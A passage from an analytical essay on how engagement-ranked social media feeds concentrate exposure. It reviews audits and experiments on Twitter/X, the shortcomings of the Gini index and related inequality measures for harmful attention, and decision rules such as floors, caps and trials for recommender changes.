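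Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter gave extra exposure to accounts that had few followers or seldom posted. Posts from accounts with fewer than 576 followers appeared about twice as often as their share of friends' posts would predict, and posts from accounts that published fewer than 1.4 times a week appeared 2.6 times as often. Posts from very active accounts appeared about 22% less often than expected. Average exposure for small accounts can rise while overall inequality also rises, if the ranking shows a reader a few small accounts often and leaves out many others. Twitter strongly favoured friends from the reader's own community, which would have this effect. It also gave extra reach to toxic and emotional posts, so showing more posts from small accounts did not by itself make the feed less toxic or emotional.

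Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, used a fairer comparison. For each of 806 American users in February 2023, they collected the first ten posts from the ranked feed and the first ten from the chronological feed, mixed them together and asked the user about every post. Ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by about a quarter of a standard deviation each, and they expressed much more anger. Users liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, but they liked political posts from the ranked feed less than political posts from the chronological feed.

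Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer posts from users' political opponents. Posts attacking those opponents remained about as common. Ranking posts this way may therefore make feeds more pleasant without giving users a fairer picture of the other side.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to see which accounts gained from ranking. They selected 376 participants, half on the left and half on the right. They measured how far one account dominated the feeds with an index that adds up the gaps between the most widely seen account and every other. The index was 0.24 for the chronological feed and 0.46 for the ranked one. It is very sensitive to the top account, which was Elon Musk's. His account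 appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The other accounts in the top ten reached about as many people in one feed as in the other.

Apart from Musk's account, the leading accounts in the two feeds had similar reach, but they gave readers very different material. Six of the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feed belonged to news organisations such as the Associated Press and the BBC. None of those six was in the ranked feed's top ten, which included several political commentators. Accounts gained more from ranking if they posted more agitating content or if Musk had replied to them or reposted them. Once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for these factors and for verification status, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage.

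### What happened when people switched feeds

Unlike an audit of what a feed contains at one moment, a field experiment can show how the feed affects the people who use it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. For some participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds.

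| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Likes on a typical (median) post | 40 | 933 |
| From news outlets | 27% | 11% |
| From political activists | 22% | 27% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |

The posts in the ranked feed were far more popular, although some of that popularity must have come from the ranking. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged with X. They also moved towards conservative positions on several issues and were more likely to start following conservative activists. Switching in either direction had no detectable effect on well-being.

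Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the accounts people follow. Someone who discovers an activist through the ranked feed may follow them, and the activist's posts then appear in the chronological feed too. The same feedback loop operates in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. So when a platform makes an existing feed more even, much of the old skew may remain because of the accounts its users already follow. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

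Ranking does not make every kind of content worse. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an experiment with 243 users, found that the ranked timeline contained less news than the chronological one, but from less extreme and marginally more reliable sources. The earlier audit, which used a few automated accounts and an older version of the algorithm, found a slight increase in junk news instead.

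### Where simulations and audits disagree

In the simulation and most of the audits, ranking by engagement concentrated exposure. The findings on extreme content differ. In the simulation, removing the ranking strengthened the link between extremity and influence, but Milli and colleagues found more partisan and hostile posts in the ranked feed.

Part of the explanation may be that "chronological" means different things. A real chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the reader follows. In the simulation, half of every timeline came from accounts the agent didn't follow. That is closer to Kalra's random feed in India, which lowered average exposure to toxic posts but raised it for people whose feeds had been the least toxic.

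The simulated ranking also differed from Twitter's because it counted reposts, whereas Twitter predicted several kinds of reaction, including replies. An angry post that drew many replies but few reposts would have ranked high on Twitter and low in the simulation.

A stronger correlation also doesn't necessarily mean that extreme users reach more people. Suppose the standard deviation of follower numbers is 20 in the base version and 8 in the chronological one. With a correlation of 0.11, an agent who is one standard deviation more partisan than average has 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 extra followers. If the correlation rises to 0.20 in the chronological version, the same agent has 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 extra. Extremity then predicts popularity better, even though extreme users have a smaller lead in followers. Since the largest following in the simulation fell from 203 to 56, something like this could have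 happened, and readers might then have seen no more extreme content than before.

Studies also disagree about political division. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a mathematical model to five years of Italian Twitter data on how people retweeted politicians and news outlets. When they simulated a chronological feed for everyone, readers spread their retweets over more sources and the separation between audiences shrank in every run. Users also made an average of 1.5 fewer retweets each month in the simulation. Larooij and Törnberg, however, found no reduction in division, and Efstratiou and colleagues found that people with the same politics had more sources in common in the chronological feed than in the ranked one.

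The model's assumptions may explain much of this. In the model, readers can retweet only sources they retweeted the month before, so a new feed redistributes attention among existing connections. Larooij and Törnberg's agents can form new connections and mostly choose others on their own side. Pisani and colleagues' model may therefore describe the first month after a change better than the second year.

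### How much of the skew a recommender can change

In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) examined posts on X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated alternative to X. The topics ranged from the war in Ukraine to *Game of Thrones*, and the YouTube data covered more than a decade. For every five-day period, the researchers calculated how many likes or comments each user's typical post received. These counts were very unequal on all three platforms, and the degree of inequality changed little over time. An engineer might therefore doubt that a recommender can do much about unequal attention.

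The researchers conclude that this inequality comes from the structure of social media and resists "surface-level interventions". But they did not test any interventions, and inequality can stay the same for years because nobody has tried to change it. They also found similar levels of inequality across topics on the same platform, and suggest that features such as recommendation systems might be responsible. If so, changing those features could change the level of inequality.

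Their measure is also poorly suited to detecting changes at the top. Pecile and colleagues calculated the Gini index from logarithms because the ordinary index is close to 1 for such data. Cutting a post from a million likes to 100,000 lowers its logarithm by only 17%, so a platform could take away most of its stars' audience without changing this version of the index much. They measured engagement instead of impressions, so the results include readers' choices as well as the platform's.

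Skew can also arise without human readers. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) analysed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the Gini index was 0.60 for the number of posts and 0.99 for upvotes. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes. The agents might have copied one another's votes or seen the same few posts at the top of the site, and these figures are consistent with either explanation.

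Unequal posting also limits how evenly a feed can spread exposure. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, the software picked agents at random, so each had about 20 turns and posted roughly equally often. On Twitter, the Gini index for friends' posts was 0.72 even before the recommender acted. A chronological feed reproduces this inequality in what readers see. Some users in Lee and Sundaram's simulations also posted far more than others, which may help explain why the timeline was the most unequal feed on their email network. To make exposure more equal than posting, a platform has to limit the exposure of its most prolific authors, as Twitter already did to some extent.

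### Whether a correction lasts

Even if a recommender reduces skew at first, the effect could fade as it learns from new clicks. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach tested this in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, using data on films, music and products. In each of 50 rounds, the recommender offered every simulated user a list of 30 items, the user chose one, and the recommender retrained with the new choices included. Without correction, nearly all the algorithms increasingly concentrated on the same items.

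Holzleitner and colleagues tried two corrections that reorder the list. One, called xQuAD, gives more space to the "long tail". These are the items left over after setting aside the most popular ones, which together account for 80% of all choices. The other, calibration, matches the list to each user's past taste for popular or obscure items. If $p_b$ is the share of a user's past choices in popularity band $b$, and $q_b$ is that band's share of the list, the mismatch is

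$$D = \sum_b p_b \log \frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

Suppose half of someone's past choices were hits and half were obscure. A list with 90% hits has a mismatch of 0.51, a list with 70% hits has 0.09, and an even split has 0. Calibration increases exposure for obscure items only among people who have shown some interest in them, which makes it less likely to waste readers' time. It doesn't aim at equality between authors, since a user who has only chosen hits will keep getting them.

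On a dataset with many ratings per film, both corrections reduced the bias towards popular items throughout the 50 rounds, but the difference was noticeable only when their weight was at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. On sparser data about products, the effect was often small. The most accurate algorithms tended to recommend fewer different items, which suggests that readers may get less accurate recommendations in exchange for more variety.

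The simulation cannot show how much listeners would lose if exposure were spread more evenly. Its users choose from the 30 listed items with equal probability and nearly always rate their choice well. When the recommender promotes an obscure song, the song therefore tends to get good ratings, and the recommender learns to promote it again. Real listeners might skip the song, and the recommender would then learn to stop offering it.

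## When a fall in skew is a good target for a recommender

An engineer may monitor the Gini index of views and investigate when it jumps. A company can go further and refuse to release changes that raise the index, or train its recommender to lower it. Each step gives the index more influence over what people see, and so requires better evidence that a lower value is an improvement.

### Noticing a problem, blocking a change and tuning a system

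An index can help an engineer notice problems as long as it moves when something worth investigating has happened. It hardly matters whether the index rises or falls, since a sudden fall in skew could mean that crowds have started mocking small accounts. A false alarm takes an analyst only an afternoon to check. Lazovich and colleagues used their metrics to find out which routes to readers were the most unequal, and described diagnosis as a first step towards reform. They also warned that a low value does not prove a system fair.

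A company that blocks any change that raises the index needs to be right that a rise is harmful, because otherwise it may block a useful feature. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, this policy would have blocked bridging-based ranking, the change that did most to weaken the link between partisanship and influence. Ghosh and colleagues describe a case where a veto is easier to defend. The company pymetrics, which screens job candidates, discards any model that fails the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Nearly every applicant wants to be selected, so the company knows that a smaller gap in selection rates is better.

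A veto can become a target without anyone intending it. Suppose a change that increases inequality has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck. If engineers test twenty versions of it and release whichever one passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

Training is the most demanding use, because the software will lower the index by whatever means costs least. A company might train its recommender to maximise

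$$\text{predicted engagement} - \lambda \times \text{Gini index}$$

where λ sets how much engagement it would give up for a fall in skew. One cheap method is to insert posts by little-known authors that readers will scroll past. Many of them would still count as impressions, since half a second on screen was enough for Twitter's logs. For five authors with 0, 0, 0, 10 and 90 views, 20 such views each would halve the index. Readers would have scrolled past a hundred posts they didn't want, and the authors would have gained nothing.

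Counting likes and retweets instead, as Ghosh and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But if the target also includes replies and quotes, a recommender may spread engagement more evenly most easily by showing an unknown author's posts to people who will argue with them.

Public health researchers have noticed the same gap between describing inequality and wanting to minimise it. *When the technical is also normative* (Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei, 2022) quotes a study which calculated that moving about 17% of childhood obesity from the poorer half of a population to the richer half would produce perfect equality. The study added that less obesity overall would be preferable. Software trained to minimise the index would not take the total amount of obesity into account.

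### What the Gini index leaves out

The Gini index doesn't change when the number of hostile messages every author receives doubles, and it also gives little weight to extreme cases. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) points out that the index is 0.5 for both an exponential distribution, where very large values are rare, and a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, where a few values can be enormous. The top 1% holds about 6% of the total in the exponential case and 22% in the Pareto case. For hostile messages, the people in that top 1% are the targets of pile-ons.

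An engineer might try to deal with ambiguous exposure by subtracting the harm it does each author from the good, then measuring the inequality of the net values with the Gini index. Some of these values will be negative. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019) explain in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* that the Lorenz curve then dips below zero, so the area between it and the diagonal can be larger than the whole triangle under the diagonal, and the index can exceed 1. According to *κ-generalized models of income and wealth distributions* (2016), the index becomes negative when the average is negative. The table shows what happens as exposure does more and more harm to one of five authors.

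| Net effect on the five authors | Total | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 20, 50 | 80 | 0.60 |
| −30, 0, 10, 20, 50 | 50 | 1.44 |
| −80, 0, 10, 20, 50 | 0 | Undefined |
| −100, 0, 10, 20, 50 | −20 | −6.40 |

The harmed author is worst off in the bottom row, which also has the lowest index. A recommender trained to minimise the index would choose that row.

Analysts often replace negative values with zeros or drop them. Replacing the harmed author's value with zero gives an index of 0.60 in every row, and dropping that author gives 0.50, so neither method shows how badly exposure hurts the author. Researchers have proposed corrections that keep the index between 0 and 1, usually by comparing a distribution with the most unequal one possible. De Battisti and colleagues note that nobody can identify the most unequal distribution if people can go into unlimited debt, because the poorest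 person can always owe the richest a little more. The harm exposure can do to an author has no obvious limit either.

### Harm suffered and harm avoided

A platform could avoid negative numbers by measuring inequality in harm alone. But the result can then depend on whether the platform counts the harm people suffer or the harm they avoid. Suppose two readers each see 100 posts a week, and a new filter reduces the toxic ones from 10 and 30 to 5 and 20. The second reader now sees four times as many toxic posts as the first, up from three times, so relative inequality in harm suffered rises. But the number of non-toxic posts they see goes from 90 and 70 to 95 and 80, so relative inequality in harm avoided falls.

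| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts seen | 10 and 30 | 5 and 20 |
| Gini index of toxic posts | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Harmless posts seen | 90 and 70 | 95 and 80 |
| Gini index of harmless posts | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Both readers are better off, and the gap between them has narrowed from 20 posts to 15. Yet the Gini index rises if an engineer counts toxic posts and falls if the engineer counts harmless ones. It rises for toxic posts because the index divides the gap by the average, and the average number of toxic posts fell proportionally more than the gap did.

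Health economists have found such reversals in real data. In *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality*, Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues (2002) compared Sweden and Australia on the eight scales of a health questionnaire. They used the concentration index, a relative of the Gini index that measures how closely good health is associated with high income. When they measured ill health instead of health, the two countries' inequality ranking reversed on two of the eight scales. *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis* finds that conclusions about changes over time can depend on the same choice, which is closer to testing a recommender before and after an update.

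Measures based on absolute differences can avoid the contradiction. *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?* (Erreygers, 2009) derived two such measures, one related to the Gini index and the other to the coefficient of variation. *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality* (Lambert and Zheng, 2011) proved that no index of relative inequality always ranks distributions the same way for attainment as for shortfall, while some absolute indices do. One of these is the absolute Gini index, which is the ordinary Gini index multiplied by the average. For the two readers, it falls from 5 to 3.75 whether the engineer counts toxic posts or harmless ones.

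In *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality*, Bosmans considers requiring the same index for both counts too demanding. He requires only that the two measures rank situations in the same order. An engineer could then keep the ordinary Gini index for harmless posts and use a matching formula for toxic ones. The reports would be consistent, but the engineer would still have to decide which count should come first.

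Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a lower value is better. If both feeds filled with toxic posts until one reader saw 95 and the other 100, the absolute Gini index would fall to 1.25. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2022), in *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*, call this the boundary problem, since people near a limit have little room to differ. They propose dividing inequality by the highest level possible for the same average. That corrects the toxic feeds' low score, but the adjusted index also rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when the filter helps both readers.

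It is also hard to decide which people should matter most. The Atkinson index gives extra weight to those with the least, which makes sense for income but not for abuse. Suppose five authors receive 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 hostile messages. If ten messages move from the author with 20 to the author with none, the Atkinson index (with ε at 0.5) falls from 0.24 to 0.14. If ten move from the author with 80 to the author with 60, it still rounds to 0.24. A platform that used this index would get far more credit for sending abuse to someone who had escaped it than for reducing the abuse aimed at the main target. The Gini index falls to 0.38 in both cases.

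In an earlier presentation of their work, Lambert and Zheng (2010) trace the problem to the difference between good and bad things. Transfers that narrow a gap can reduce inequality in either, but extra concern for people who have little of something is appropriate only when that thing is good. *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks* (2012) argues more broadly against applying the Atkinson index and similar measures to people's risks of death.

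Other researchers prefer to adapt the measures. Sheriff and Maguire (2014), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, show that the Atkinson index is unsuitable for pollution and recommend the rarely used Kolm-Pollak index. A version of it for harms also reflects the total. It gives the amount of harm per person that would be as bad, if everyone suffered equally, as the actual distribution:

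$$E = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\kappa x_i}\right)$$

A larger κ gives more weight to the people who suffer most. With κ at 0.05, the hostile messages sent to the five authors are as bad as if each author had received 56.8. Moving ten messages to the author who had none lowers this figure by only 0.1, while moving ten away from the main target lowers it by 2.1. Doubling everyone's messages raises it to 130.7. The formula assumes that each further message hurts more than the last, so it would be a poor guide for a leaked home address.

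### Deciding before the evidence is in

A company may have to decide about a change without knowing what exposure does to its authors. Suppose that flattening would gain 9.7 units of welfare if views bring a diminishing benefit, and lose 9.7 if they do harm mostly through first exposures. If $p$ is the probability that views are beneficial, the expected result is

$$9.7p - 9.7(1-p) = 9.7(2p-1)$$

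The change therefore pays in expectation only if $p$ is above one half. This assumes that a first view would do as much harm in one case as it would do good in the other. In general, with a possible benefit $B$ and a possible loss $L$, flattening pays when

$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, the company needs to be more than 75% confident of a benefit. If it would be ten times as large, the threshold is 91%. Such ratios are plausible when the benefit is a slightly larger audience and the harm is being stalked. Readers' losses raise the threshold too. If readers lose 0.05 units for each of the 70 views moved, the possible gain falls to 6.2 and the possible loss rises to 13.2, so the company needs to be about 68% confident.

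The same formula gives the value of a trial. At 60% confidence and equal stakes, releasing the change immediately has an expected value of 1.9. A perfect trial would let the company release the change only if it was beneficial, for an expected value of 0.6 × 9.7 = 5.8. The trial is therefore worth up to 3.9 units. A trial that is right 80% of the time is worth half as much.

A company that is already 90% confident would gain nothing from that imperfect trial, because it would still be 69% confident after a bad result and would release the change anyway. But if the possible harm is three times the benefit, 69% is below the threshold for release, so a bad result would stop the release and the trial would be worth about 0.6 units. Trials are most useful when their results could change the decision, so a company should agree in advance which result would make it abandon the change.

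A trial on 1% of authors also puts far fewer people at risk than a full release. Releasing the change and reversing it later is a reasonable substitute only if the harm can also be reversed.

The calculation treats all authors as alike. If 60% of authors benefit and 40% suffer the opposite effect, the expected result is the same as when the company is 60% confident that everyone benefits. But when authors differ, letting them decline exposure would do more good than a better estimate of the average effect.

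### Separate counts, paired measures and limits

A simple improvement is to count praise and attacks separately, instead of adding them together as a count of quotes does. *Decomposition of the Gini index* (Ostasiewicz and Vernizzi, 2018) takes a similar approach to household income. In the Italian survey it uses, about a fifth of households had negative income from financial investments, too many to drop or treat as zero. The paper splits this income into gains and losses and measures how each contributed to inequality.

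Suppose five authors on a feed receive 0, 0, 0, 10 and 90 admiring quotes. After an update, each receives 20 quotes, but the three who had none before receive only mocking ones. The Gini index of quotes falls from 0.76 to 0. Counting the two kinds separately shows that admiring quotes have fallen from 100 to 40 and mocking ones have risen from 0 to 60. The company still needs a reliable way to tell admiration from mockery, and software often misses sarcasm. It could ask a sample of authors which quotes they welcomed and use the answers to estimate how often the software is wrong.

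Lum and Lazovich propose that A/B tests track reader satisfaction alongside inequality of exposure, so that a company can tell when a more equal distribution means readers see fewer posts they enjoy. Ideally, the company would compare each author's reach with how many people want to read that author, though follower counts are a poor guide to that number.

A measure of reader satisfaction would probably detect a feed full of unwanted posts but not a pile-on that the crowd enjoys, so authors need a separate measure, such as a survey about whether they felt safe and welcomed the attention. The company also needs a rule for when the two measures conflict. For example, it could release a feed that spreads exposure more evenly only if neither readers' nor authors' answers get worse by more than a small amount set in advance. It should check the most heavily exposed authors separately, because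 an average can hide severe harm to a few people.

Floors and ceilings can address specific problems without making the whole distribution more equal. A floor could guarantee an audience to every author who wants one. It should count only views from readers with some interest in the subject, or the recommender could meet it by showing posts to people who scroll past them. A ceiling could limit how many toxic posts any reader sees. At 20 a month, it would nearly halve the exposure of the heaviest viewers in Kalra's study. The least exposed would be no worse off as long as the platform didn't show them the excess posts instead.

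The right levels depend on how much each additional view helps or harms. A ceiling on exposure helps most when harm grows with repeated views, but it does little for someone who can be badly hurt by a single post.

### A boost for new authors and a cap on viral posts

A more cautious rule is to make only changes that would be an improvement, or at least do no harm, under every plausible account of what exposure does. Two examples show how demanding this rule is. Suppose five authors have 0, 0, 0, 10 and 90 views. A boost for new authors changes these to 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60. A cap on viral posts instead cuts the top author to 40 views, and nobody receives the other 50 because readers close the app. The table shows the total effect of each change on authors, and values are comparable only within a row.

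| What x views do to an author | No change | Boost | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, with diminishing returns (√x) | 12.6 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| Harm that accelerates (−x²/100) | −82 | −40 | −17 |
| Help at first, then harm (x − x²/80) | −2.5 | 50 | 28.8 |
| Harm, mostly from the first exposures (−√x) | −12.6 | −20.4 | −9.5 |
| Help only from 50 views up | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gini index of views | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

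The boost lowers the Gini index much more than the cap does, but the cap is better for authors in both rows where every view does harm. Neither change passes the test in all five rows. The boost fails if harm comes mostly from first exposures, and the cap fails if views bring a diminishing benefit or if authors need 50 views to earn anything.

The platform can make both changes safer by narrowing them. If it offers the boost only to authors who ask for it, and tells them the risks, it excludes most of the people a first exposure would harm. If it caps only posts that draw mostly hostile replies, it is unlikely to take away a welcome audience or someone's income. Under the remaining possibilities, each change leaves authors at least as well off in total as before. Mistakes would still happen, because authors can misjudge the risk and software can misclassify replies.

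The boost would satisfy someone who favours equal exposure by default if skew fell across all authors, not just those in the experiment. Someone who wants exposure to follow merit would treat it as a way to learn about authors with no record, and would end it once the platform could judge how relevant their posts were. A welfarist would want evidence that new authors gain more than popular authors and readers lose. A prioritarian would give extra weight to new authors who are badly off, but not to a large company that had just opened an account. People concerned with harmful exposure would first check how many of the new accounts belonged to fraudsters, and would reject the boost if readers saw more harmful posts in total. Supporters of the fair-chance view would require that authors be free to decline the boost, and would want equally good posts to get the same chance whatever the author's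 race. They would not mind if the Gini index stayed high because many authors declined.

The cap is harder to justify as a general rule. The default view supports it if the views go to other authors and there is no good reason for a post to keep its original audience, but there clearly is one for an evacuation notice during a wildfire. Proportional merit also counts against a single limit for all posts, because some are relevant to millions of people and others to thirty. A welfarist would want to know whether the attention was welcome and what people did instead of reading the post.

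Someone who wants less harmful exposure would cap only harmful posts, and would require the posts shown in their place to be less harmful. Under the fair-chance view, authors should be able to cap the exposure of their own posts, and the platform should impose a cap only to protect other people. The platform should also tell authors about any limit it imposes, which TikTok failed to do for its "special users".
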